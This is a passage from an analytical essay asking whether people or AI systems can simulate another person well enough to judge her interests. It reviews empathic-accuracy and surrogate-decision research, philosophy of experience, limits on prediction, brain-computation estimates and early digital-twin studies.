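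In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to name emotions, spot fake smiles or detect lies from photographs or short videos of strangers. Those who imagined being the other person reported trying harder to do so and took longer, but they were slightly less accurate (d = −0.26, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations). In the next nine, nearly all the participants predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner or somebody they had just met, such as how much the other person would like a film, a sexist joke or washing the dishes. Imagining didn't help here either. Across all 25 experiments the effect was small (d = −0.23) and individual results varied a lot, so it is safer to conclude that imagining didn't help than that it made people less accurate.

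The instruction did make people less self-centred. In one task, a girl puts something away and someone moves it while she is out. Participants who imagined being the girl were less likely to expect her to look in the new place, which they knew about and she didn't. Eyal and colleagues think that people who set aside their own point of view still have to replace it with something, and that the replacement is often no more accurate.

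The last experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, predicted on a seven-point scale how far their partner would agree with 20 statements, such as one about having old-fashioned tastes. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

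| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's answers | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method they liked | 4.90 | 0.50 | 12.60 |
| Imagined being the partner | 3.95 | 0.39 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.81 | 14.80 |

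Someone who picked numbers at random would get about 2.9 exactly right, and people who imagined being their partner got only about one more right. Asking helped a lot, and those who asked about everything would probably have scored higher if they hadn't had to turn a spoken answer into a number. But the askers were hardly more confident than anyone else. On average, participants thought they had got about 14 right when they had got about six. If the sister's confidence works the same way, her feeling that she knows her sister is poor evidence that she does.

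A simulation theorist can object that the control groups may have been simulating too. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in those groups was already making inferences about another person's mind. The experiments therefore show that deliberately trying harder to imagine another mind doesn't help, but they leave open how much people simulate without being told to. They also suggest that the extra effort doesn't help because imagination can only rearrange what the observer already knows, and long-standing couples lacked information about each other.

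Asking about half the statements improved accuracy only on that half. But the statements came from a survey whose items were meant to be unrelated, so this is weak evidence against building a general model of a person from a few conversations. The violinist's views on teaching, pupils and concerts are surely more closely related. The answers were also all opinions and preferences that people already had, so nobody had to predict what their partner would want after learning something new, let alone what would be good for them.

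### Predicting a patient's choice

A surrogate, usually a relative, makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. Doctors ask surrogates to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgment. To test how well surrogates can do this, researchers describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still decide, and ask whether the patient would want a treatment such as a ventilator. They separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

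David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 19,526 comparisons, involving 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

The figure has hardly changed since. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71% for scenarios involving dementia or similar conditions. About half of the results were between 64% and 75%. The highest, 100%, came from an experimental group of only eight pairs, in which the surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia.

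Whether 70% accuracy is good depends on how varied the patients' answers are. Another study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, used imaginary strokes. In its first scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the choices, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted the drug would have scored 97.5%. In the second scenario, the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. Surrogates scored 87%, and always predicting the drug would have scored 90.5%.

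The usual way to allow for this is a statistic called kappa. If p is the actual rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, given how often each group says yes, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first stroke scenario, p is 0.96 and c is 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. In the fourth scenario, about joining a clinical trial, it is −0.02.

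A surrogate would need to know the individual patient to predict a choice that differed from the majority's. Five patients refused the drug in the first scenario, and surrogates identified one of them. Nineteen wanted the procedure in the second, and surrogates identified two. In the third, 43 wanted to join a trial rather than simply have the drug, and surrogates identified nine. Surrogates therefore predicted 12 of the 67 minority choices, and most of their apparent success came from knowing what people in general want.

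William Smucker and colleagues got a similar result for life support in 2000, with 401 pairs. Surrogates were right about three-quarters of the time, and a rule that always predicted the most common choice did about as well. This suggests the stroke result isn't just due to families rarely discussing clot removal.

### How well patients predict themselves

Patients sometimes change their own answers, which might make it impossible for surrogates to predict them perfectly. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that asked patients the same questions again later. In most of these studies, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. This test-retest consistency looks very close to surrogates' accuracy, which might suggest that relatives predict patients about as well as anyone could.

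That would be a mistake. Suppose a patient wavers, and gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p each time. Two of her answers will match if both are her usual one or neither is, so the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)². If her answers match 70% of the time, p is about 0.82. Someone who knew her usual answer would therefore predict her correctly 82% of the time. If her answers matched 80% of the time, the limit would be 89%. Surrogates do fall short of what is possible, but by less than a comparison with 100% would suggest. (The sum assumes that she is wavering. If she has really changed her mind, a good enough observer could notice, and the limit would be higher.)

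The patients' own answers, which these studies treat as correct, may also be wrong. The studies use hypothetical illnesses because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out, nobody can find out what patients want while they can't decide. The patient is usually well enough to be interviewed and is guessing what she would want in a coma or with severe dementia. If her daughter gives a different answer, the daughter has failed to match that guess, and it is possible that neither of them knows what the mother would want.

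### Whether talking beforehand helps

The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's decisions better after discussing them with the patient. Clayton and colleagues list five articles in which planning or discussion was associated with greater accuracy. In one, from 1998, Daniel Sulmasy and colleagues studied 300 pairs and found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. But families who talk may already be closer, which could explain the difference. In a survey of 2,750 couples, people who had discussed the decisions were less likely to say they were unsure, but no less likely to be wrong. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, also describes surrogates' accuracy as hard to improve by planning.

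A randomised trial is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which families choose to talk. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports one such trial. Some patients wrote down their wishes, and some of those patients also discussed them with their surrogates. Neither step made the surrogates significantly more accurate at predicting what the patients wanted.

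The couples who asked each other about 20 statements improved a great deal and these families didn't, probably because the couples discussed the exact questions on the test. A conversation about death tends to be more general. A mother might tell her son that she doesn't want to be a vegetable, and he still wouldn't know whether she would accept a feeding tube for two weeks after a stroke. To work that out, he has to know how she would apply her own principle. That step requires something like simulation, and people seem to be bad at it.

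### Choosing as the patient would, or choosing well for her

All of these studies count a surrogate as wrong if she doesn't predict the patient's choice. But many surrogates are trying to do what is best for the patient, not to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 former surrogates about using an algorithm to predict what patients want. Five had no use for it, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests.

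An odd result from Sulmasy's 1998 study may illustrate the difference. Surrogates who had experience with life-sustaining treatments were less accurate, with odds of a correct prediction only 0.41 times those of other surrogates. Perhaps they projected their own bad memories onto the patient. Or perhaps they knew what a ventilator is like and predicted what the patient would have said if she had known too. On the full-information account, such a surrogate could mispredict the patient's choice but be right about her interests. We can't distinguish these explanations using this study, or any other that uses the patient's present answer as the standard.

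A few studies asked about values instead of treatments, which seems a little closer to interests. In one that Clayton and colleagues review, 267 people caring for a relative with cognitive impairment could generally tell which values mattered to the relative, but underestimated how much 16 of the 24 values mattered. In another, with 228 pairs, carers underestimated how much their relatives cared about not being a burden and about seeing other people. This kind of mistake would matter most in a case like the violinist's. Her sister knows that playing is important to her, and her daughter too. The decision depends on how important, and carers in these studies tended to underestimate that.

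### Borrowing one's own mind

When people lack information about someone, they tend to assume that person is like them. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) asked surrogates what the patient would want and what they would want for themselves. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'.

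Simulation is supposed to work by projection, which can work well between people who are alike. Eyal and colleagues mention a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything. In Eyal and colleagues' own experiments, some participants were told to assume this, and it didn't make them significantly less accurate.

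They also describe an experiment in which participants guessed how strangers felt about a series of emotional pictures. Some watched the stranger's face on video, while others saw the pictures themselves. Those who saw the pictures did far better, although they tended to think watching faces would work well. A person who notices her own reaction to a picture of a car crash can predict fairly well how almost anyone else would react to it. Someone with a theory of which pictures upset people could do the same, so the experiment doesn't prove that the participants were simulating, but the result is what one would expect if they were.

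Simulation becomes less accurate as people differ more. In a study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates predicted less accurately when they and the patient rated quality of life differently. Research on autism raises the same issue between groups. Psychologists long described autistic people as bad at reading minds. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to understand because they experience the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem.

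Some studies support this. Edey and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, had autistic and non-autistic people move triangles to act out states of mind such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were worse at recognising what the autistic people had acted out. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had groups pass a story from person to person, and more of it was lost when autistic and non-autistic people alternated than when everyone was autistic or everyone was non-autistic. But in a larger study they published in 2025, mixed groups passed on information about as well as the others. It is plausible that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, though how much depends on the task, and retelling a story may not require much mind-reading.

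### Bats and former violinists

The philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about a much larger difference, the one between humans and bats. Nagel says that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sending out shrieks and detecting the echoes, a sense unlike any that humans have. You can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in your mouth and hanging upside down all day. Nagel argues that this tells you only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat, because you can draw only on your own experience to imagine it.

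Nagel thinks the same barrier is a matter of degree and exists between some humans, for example between him and a person deaf and blind from birth. He hopes that somebody will eventually develop a way to describe experiences to those who can't have them.

His argument is about what experience is like. How much it limits our knowledge of interests depends on what interests are. If they consist in how life feels, much of what is good for a bat may be hidden from us. We can still know, without being able to echolocate, that a torn wing is bad for a bat. The limit matters when someone has to compare two experiences from the inside, as the violinist must.

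The person choosing hasn't experienced both of her options either. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices lead to experiences the chooser can't imagine beforehand. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without having it, like tasting a durian for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what you care about most. Becoming a parent can be both. Paul compares it to deciding whether to become a vampire when all your friends who have become one say it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try.

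Paul argues that people normally make big decisions by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be for them. With a transformative experience, they can't imagine the outcome accurately, and they can't rely on their present preferences to judge it, because the experience may replace those preferences. They could still choose based on whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become. That seems a weak reason for the violinist to lose the use of her hand.

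Critics reply that she can rely on the reports of former players. Paul doesn't deny that these are evidence, but she objects that someone who relied on them alone would be leaving one of the most personal decisions of her life to statistics. This seems right about how making the decision would feel. The objection is weaker against an observer who wants to know how things would turn out, and who never had the violinist's point of view to give up.

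People who try to imagine such a change also tend to picture the change itself and not the life after it. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) had sighted people do tasks in a blindfold. Afterwards, they judged blind people to be less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. They had learned what the first few minutes of blindness are like, but nothing about being blind after years of practice. The violinist may be making the same mistake when she pictures her left hand lying still.

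So a former cellist with a damaged hand may be a better model of her than her sister, who is more like her now and shares her upbringing and much of her outlook. He may share neither, but he resembles the person she would become in the respect she finds hardest to imagine.

### Two claims about human limits

Humans can still simulate each other to some extent. People who saw the emotional pictures predicted strangers' reactions well, relying on little except their own reactions. Even Stich and Nichols allow that people may use their own reasoning to work out what somebody will infer when they already know the premises. People are bad at supplying the premises, though, and concentrating doesn't make them better at it. None of these studies shows anyone reproducing a long stretch of another person's reasoning about a hard decision, and the empathic accuracy scores give some reason to doubt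 that people can.

The surrogate studies give some support to a more modest claim, that people can simulate each other only when the choice is familiar. In a study of 60 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review, surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want 51% of the time for their present health, 36% for a severe stroke with coma and 30% for cancer. In Smucker's study, accuracy reached 99% for present health. But when nearly everyone would accept a treatment, surrogates can score high without simulating the patient.

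Familiarity is not enough either. The couples who had been together for ten years, using whatever method they liked, exactly predicted only about a quarter of their partners' opinions about everyday matters. Familiarity may not even be necessary, if the former cellist can help the violinist with a choice that is new to her. Accuracy probably depends more on whether two people are alike in the respect that matters to the decision. If so, people should simulate each other fairly well when they are weighing the same kind of thing with similar values, even if neither has faced the decision before, and a married couple should do poorly when they differ about something they have never discussed.

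## How much more capable than a person an AI would need to be

People simulate each other best when they are alike in whatever matters to the decision. An AI has no childhood to compare with the violinist's and no hand to lose, so it would have to make up for the missing resemblance. It might do this by being more capable than she is, which could mean representing more complicated patterns of thought, thinking faster, reasoning more deeply about what others think, or having more computing power and data. An AI could have a lot of one of these and little of another, and how much it needs is a separate question for each.

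### Representing what the target does

*more on predicting agents* uses a game to show why a predictor needs enough capacity to represent its target. The target follows a rule that turns each situation into an action, with the situation written as a number x and the action as a number y. The rule is a polynomial of degree k, which means its highest power of x is k. The predictor watches the target and looks for a polynomial that fits, but it can only represent polynomials up to degree j.

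Suppose the target's rule is y = x³, so k is 3. A predictor with j = 2 sees the target's output at x = 0, 1 and 2, and finds that 3x² − 2x fits all three points exactly.

| Situation (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target does (x³) | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| What the predictor expects (3x² − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 8 | 21 | 280 |

The predictor makes its first mistake at x = 3. It can detect the mistake but can't correct it, because no polynomial of degree 2 passes through all four points from 0 to 3. Its mistakes also grow as the situations become less familiar, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use the violinist's past choices to predict how she would view a life without playing.

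A predictor with j = 3 gets everything right after four observations. The post says the predictor can succeed in principle if j is greater than k, and will usually make some mistakes if j is less than k, but it omits the case where they are equal. Equal capacity is enough, given k + 1 exact observations in different situations. Suppose two polynomials of degree k or less both fit those observations. Subtracting one from the other gives a polynomial of degree k or less that is zero in k + 1 places. Such a polynomial can't have more than k zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so the two polynomials must be the same.

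Extra capacity can even make prediction harder. A predictor with j = 4 could fit the first four observations with x³ + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 88 at x = 4, where the target gives 64. It needs either a fifth observation or a preference for simpler rules to rule this out.

So on this measure an AI would only have to match the person it was simulating. Humans presumably come close to matching each other already, since their brains are built alike, so lack of capacity is probably not the main reason they predict each other so badly. Predicting someone's answers to narrow questions also takes less capacity. One reply to the post points out that a child asked for 2 + 2 might answer "green", whereas education has made adults very predictable on that subject. But nobody, however intelligent, can predict a true random number generator. If chance events would decide whether the violinist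 was glad to have had the operation, even the most capable AI could only tell her the odds.

### Thinking faster than the target

In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person can always defeat a predictor. Suppose the violinist cared only about proving her surgeons' prediction wrong. She could in principle get whatever data and theory they used, repeat their calculation, and do the opposite of what it predicted.

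David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could have enough time. To predict her, the surgeons have to work out everything she will do before she decides, including her repetition of their calculation, so they need more steps than she does. But she can escape them only by repeating their whole calculation and then reversing the result, which takes more steps than theirs. Either side could win, but Scriven's argument requires both to finish, which is impossible.

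Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved a more exact result about this race. He considered deciders that work like computer programs and answer yes or no within a time limit, with time measured in computational steps. (If a decider hasn't answered in time, that counts as no.) He asked whether any general method could predict all of these deciders within the same limit. Suppose one could:

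1. Somebody numbers all the deciders, and builds one called Contrary. When Contrary receives a decider's number, it uses the method to predict what that decider would answer if it received its own number. Contrary then gives the opposite answer.
2. Reversing an answer takes hardly any time, so Contrary also finishes within the limit. It is therefore one of the deciders that the method is supposed to predict.
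3. Somebody gives Contrary its own number. Contrary answers the opposite of what the method predicts that Contrary will answer.
4. The method is wrong about Contrary, so it can't predict all of the deciders after all.

A general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting. Lloyd concludes that predicting a person's decision takes at least as much effort as making it. This goes further than his proof, which rules out a single quick method that works for every decider but allows quick methods for many of them. He gives a counterexample himself. For years he had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that he might choose anything, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

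The result also concerns the number of steps, not how long they take. An AI that took a thousand times as many steps as the violinist could still finish before her if it performed each step a million times as fast. Lloyd himself imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than real time and announces the decision before the brain reaches it.

The violinist, in any case, wants her surgeons to get the answer right, whereas Contrary forces the method to take longer only because it reads the prediction and does the opposite. The surgeons might still change her decision by telling her what they predict. If she were contrary, no prediction they announced would come true. If she made up her own mind regardless, exactly one of the two possible predictions, that she would have the operation or that she would refuse it, would come true. If she were very suggestible, she would do whatever they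 predicted, so either prediction would come true if announced, and neither would be evidence about what is good for her.

The speed the AI needs therefore depends on what it is simulating. It has to be only slightly faster than she is to follow her thinking this week and finish before she does. If she were unconscious, it could be slower, as long as it finished before the surgeons had to act. It would have to be enormously faster only if it had to simulate years of her life before she decided.

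### Reasoning one level deeper

A fast observer can still misread somebody who is thinking about the observer. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, study agents that model each other to a limited depth. The simplest agents react to events and don't model anyone. A level-0 agent assumes that others are like this, a level-1 agent assumes that others are at level 0, and so on.

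One of their games is a repeated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers to share some money, and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the money is £10 and the receiver would be content with £2. He is at level 1 and knows that the sender is trying to learn the least he will take, so he rejects £2 and £3 in the early rounds. The sender, at level 0, considers explanations such as "he rejects anything under £3" and "he rejects anything under £4", correctly works out that the second fits better, and becomes confident that he won't take less than £4. It never considers that he might be bluffing, so more rejections like these only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

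The sender can't solve this by thinking harder at its own level. To model an agent that is modelling it, the sender would have to model itself from the outside. Alon and colleagues connect this limit to the logical paradoxes of self-reference. But the sender may notice that the receiver's behaviour doesn't fit any of its models, much as the predictor with j = 2 could see that its curve was wrong. Alon and colleagues gave their agents a way to detect such mismatches and stop trusting their models. The agents could then act defensively, for instance by making the game worse for both sides. In the games they tested, this made outcomes fairer and reduced exploitation.

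The violinist might do something similar without meaning any harm. Suppose she calmly tells the surgeons that she has accepted dying, because she thinks they will question her competence if she cries. An AI at level 0 would treat her calm as evidence of how she feels. To understand her, it would have to model what she believes the surgeons will infer. Without that, even an extremely intelligent AI would misread her, while one that reasoned just one level deeper than she does could get it right.

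Depth can matter even when nobody is hiding anything. The violinist might worry that her daughter thinks she would rather have died than stop playing. This is a thought about her daughter's thought about the violinist's wishes. If the worry affects her decision, a simulation has to include every level of that thought.

David Wolpert, a physicist who studies the limits of computation, showed in 2008 that two devices can't both infer everything about each other. In a simple version of the argument, somebody asks machine A whether machine B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. If A is right, the two machines give the same answer. If B is right, they give different answers. So at least one of them is wrong, however fast they are and however much information they have. The argument assumes that somebody can choose each machine's question independently.

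This rules out complete mutual simulation, but two partners can still each know what the other would like for dinner. It also allows an AI to simulate the violinist completely, provided that she can't completely simulate the AI. That condition is easy to meet, but it means she couldn't check the AI's reasoning by running it herself.

### Computing power

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers) a computer carries out per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He mainly considered how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms, how much artificial systems use to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and how much physics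 allows a brain to do with so little energy.

Carlsmith finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task would take more than 10²¹. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and says that neuroscientists don't agree about them. The estimates also depend on having the right software, which may be very hard to create.

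A computer that met this standard could match the violinist's thinking ability without working the way her mind does. Copying a brain may take much more computing power. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much would be needed for copies at different levels of detail. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, their figures were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels that experts at their workshop found most plausible. The more detailed copies include more of the chemistry inside each neuron.

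*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the 2008 estimates as ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and says the uncertainty remains because nobody knows which biological details matter. It uses "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, and "simulation" for one that only matches the outputs. A simulation in this sense is just a predictive model, and a reasoning model of the violinist falls between a simulation and an emulation.

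They also made their own estimates, using fairly simple models of neurons. By these estimates, the largest AI data centres could in theory simulate a human brain in real time. But the models leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so the simulated brain couldn't form new memories and would be no use for finding out how somebody changes over ten years.

Researchers have simulated about as many neurons as a human brain has, but not at the brain's speed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Lu and colleagues inferred its connections from brain imaging that shows how regions are linked, not how individual neurons are, so the model isn't a copy of any particular person's brain.

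### Ten years of reflection in a day

Suppose the surgeons want to know by tomorrow what the violinist would think after ten years without playing. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so the simulation has to run at about 3,650 times real-time speed. This requires 3.65 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if simulating a brain in real time takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3.65 × 10²⁸ if it takes 10²⁵.

Zanichelli and colleagues use xAI's Colossus data centre as a comparison. It was built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could in theory reach a little over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The table shows how long it would take to simulate ten years of one brain at a constant 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

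| Estimate | FLOP/s in real time | Time for ten years on Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the plausible range | 10¹³ | 32 seconds |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 53 minutes |
| Carlsmith, high end of the plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 3.7 days |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, least detailed of the three | 10¹⁸ | 37 days |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, middle | 10²² | 1,000 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, most detailed of the three | 10²⁵ | 1 million years |

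A data centre ten times as powerful would divide all of these times by ten, but it matters much more which row is right. If matching the brain's abilities is enough, the surgeons could have their answer within the hour, but getting it within a day would take 365 million data centres like Colossus if they need the most detailed copy.

Even the favourable rows are too optimistic, because brain simulations are often slowed by storing each neuron's state and sending signals between chips rather than by arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing power has roughly tripled while the speed of the connections between chips has grown only about 1.4 times. A typical simulation updates all of its neurons every tenth of a millisecond. At 3,650 times real-time speed, it would have to do so every 27 nanoseconds. Light travels about eight metres in that time, so chips at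 opposite ends of a large building couldn't exchange results at every step. They might not need to, since signals also take time to cross a brain, and some programs save work by updating only when a neuron fires. But adding more buildings would not by itself make one brain run faster.

At the speed Lu and colleagues achieved, simulating ten years of life would take 650 to 1,190 years. To finish in a day, their model would have to run at least 237,000 times as fast.

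The violinist's view of teaching would also depend on her pupils, her daughter and whoever else she met during the ten years. If the surgeons simulated 20 other people in the same detail, and ran ten versions of her future to see whether chance events change the result, they would need 210 times as much computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, Colossus would take nearly eight days, slightly longer than she has to decide.

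These figures cover only running the model. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition system that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it takes to classify one image. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much computation it would take to fit a model to a brain, because that depends too much on the model and the data. For a model of one particular person, fitting might take more computation than running it.

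### What the AI would have to know about her

The surgeons could learn about the violinist from this computation only if the model was of her. The most direct source of data would be her brain. But to map the connections between neurons, researchers have to preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. They can only do this after death, so even if the technique worked perfectly, it couldn't help a living patient make a decision.

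Brain mapping is also far from working on a whole human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain would need roughly a million times as much storage. Software identified about 16,000 cells in the sample, but experts took more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the original release contained only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years. One new AI system reportedly makes the checking 84 times faster on good images, which would still leave nearly two million working years.

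Methods that work on living people show much less. A functional MRI scanner measures blood oxygen, and each point in a typical image combines the activity of tens of thousands of neurons or more. The signal is also so slow that more than 20 spoken words can affect a single image. Electrodes can pick out individual neurons, but in one study surgeons recorded at most about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible. Without such recordings, a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect each other.

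That leaves what the violinist says, writes and does. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that this is enough to recover a mind. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. A true copy of the brain would either remember or report that it didn't.

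If the violinist had written 500 words a day for thirty years, her diary would contain roughly 260 million bits. The lowest of the 2008 estimates for storing a human brain is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 20 million times as much.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of what her brain contains is not unique to her. She sees, balances and understands grammar in much the same way as everyone else. An AI that already knew a great deal about people would need to learn only the differences that affect her decision, though it is hard to say how many there are. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so if she answered a question every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the AI would learn at most about 20,000 bits in a week. That is far too little to copy a brain, but it could be enough if a few hundred facts about her settle the matter and the AI knows what to ask.

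The choice of questions matters more than the amount of data. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passively recording a brain often can't determine how it works, because many different models fit the same recordings. Researchers learn more by switching particular neurons on or off and watching what changes. An interviewer can do something similar by asking the violinist whether she would still refuse if her daughter were already grown up, or if she could keep enough movement to play simple pieces. Thirty years of diary entries might not cover either question. Her answers could rule out some models of her that fit everything she has done so far.

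Digital twins are AI models set up to answer as a particular person would. They are attempts to simulate someone's mind without a brain scan, and researchers can measure how often a twin's answers match the person's. But even a patient interviewer couldn't learn from the violinist what she can't yet imagine about her later years.

### Whether a compressed model would be enough

Many people who think about advanced AI expect that it wouldn't simulate anyone exactly. You can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. A programmer can read a short program that adds up a list of numbers and know what it will do with any ordinary list without running it. Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's way. The surgeons want to know whether the violinist would be glad to have had the operation, and they don't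 need to know every thought that would lead her to that view.

An exact copy might be impossible, because tiny errors in a model of the brain can grow until it no longer matches the original. Zanichelli and colleagues say that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting errors smaller than the variation in the brain's own responses to the same event. A similar standard would make sense for the violinist's conclusions. If her feelings about teaching would vary from one morning to the next, a model that stays within that range is accurate enough.

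But the chess and programming examples are less encouraging than they look. The programmer can understand the short program because somebody wrote it to do one simple thing, whereas nobody designed the violinist's mind for others to read. A model also has to leave out the right details, which is hard because almost any of the violinist's beliefs could turn out to matter (Heal's relevance problem). The request for a cello may not have affected anything she has done so far, so a model that ignored it would have predicted her perfectly. But after the operation, teaching her daughter to play might become the most important thing in her life.

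Somebody could test the compressed model against a detailed one, but only if they had the detailed one. They could also test it on former musicians whose later lives are already known, to see whether it works for people like her. That is probably the best evidence anyone could get.

Some compression plausibly works, because people often simplify their models of each other, for instance by keeping track of what somebody knows instead of everything the person believes. Lloyd's theorem also allows a shortcut for one particular person, as long as no shortcut works for everybody.

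But this objection applies more to copying brains than to the simulation requirement. A model that left out the violinist's neurons but kept the steps of her reasoning would still be simulating her, and the computation it needed might be closer to Carlsmith's figures than to Sandberg and Bostrom's.

### Why no single ratio answers the question

The requirements for an AI to know a person's interests don't combine into a single multiple of her intelligence, such as ten or a thousand. The AI's capacity to represent her thinking need only equal her own, a ratio of one. It needs one extra level of depth, which is a difference, not a ratio. The speed required could be slower than real time for an unconscious patient, or 3,650 times real time for somebody who wants a decade of reflection by tomorrow. The amount of data it needs about her isn't a measure of intelligence.

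Having more of one requirement can also partly make up for having less of another. An AI that could ask the violinist questions would need less computing power to work out how she thinks. One that had followed hundreds of former musicians might not have to simulate ten years of her life. Suppose one AI runs on the world's largest data centre but has only her medical file, while another thinks no faster than she does but has spent the week talking to her and to former players. The slower AI would probably judge her interests better.

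The violinist's sister has roughly the same capacity as the violinist, and can often reason a level deeper about her when she tries. But she lacks the right information, and the time to follow ten years of somebody else's thoughts. If the decision depends mostly on information, an AI might do better than the sister without being more intelligent, because it asked better questions and remembered all the answers. If the decision depends on following those ten years of thoughts, no human could do it, and whether an AI could depends largely on which row of the table is right.

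## How well present AI systems predict individual people

Researchers have already built digital twins of several thousand people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin as an incomplete model by design, made from one person's real answers, which only has to be close enough to be useful. Researchers usually build and test one like this:

1. They collect information about a person through an interview, a survey or both.
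2. They put this information into a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers.
3. They ask the model questions that the person has already answered, but whose answers they kept out of the prompt.
4. They compare the two sets of answers.

### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI system interviewed each participant aloud for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on society and making up follow-up questions as it went. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments.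 Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games. Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, and its current figures come from simulations using Claude Opus 5.5.

On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a simulation given a person's interview and other survey answers gave the same answer as the person 72.8% of the time. A simulation given only basic facts such as age, race and politics matched the person's answer 60.4% of the time. The participants repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

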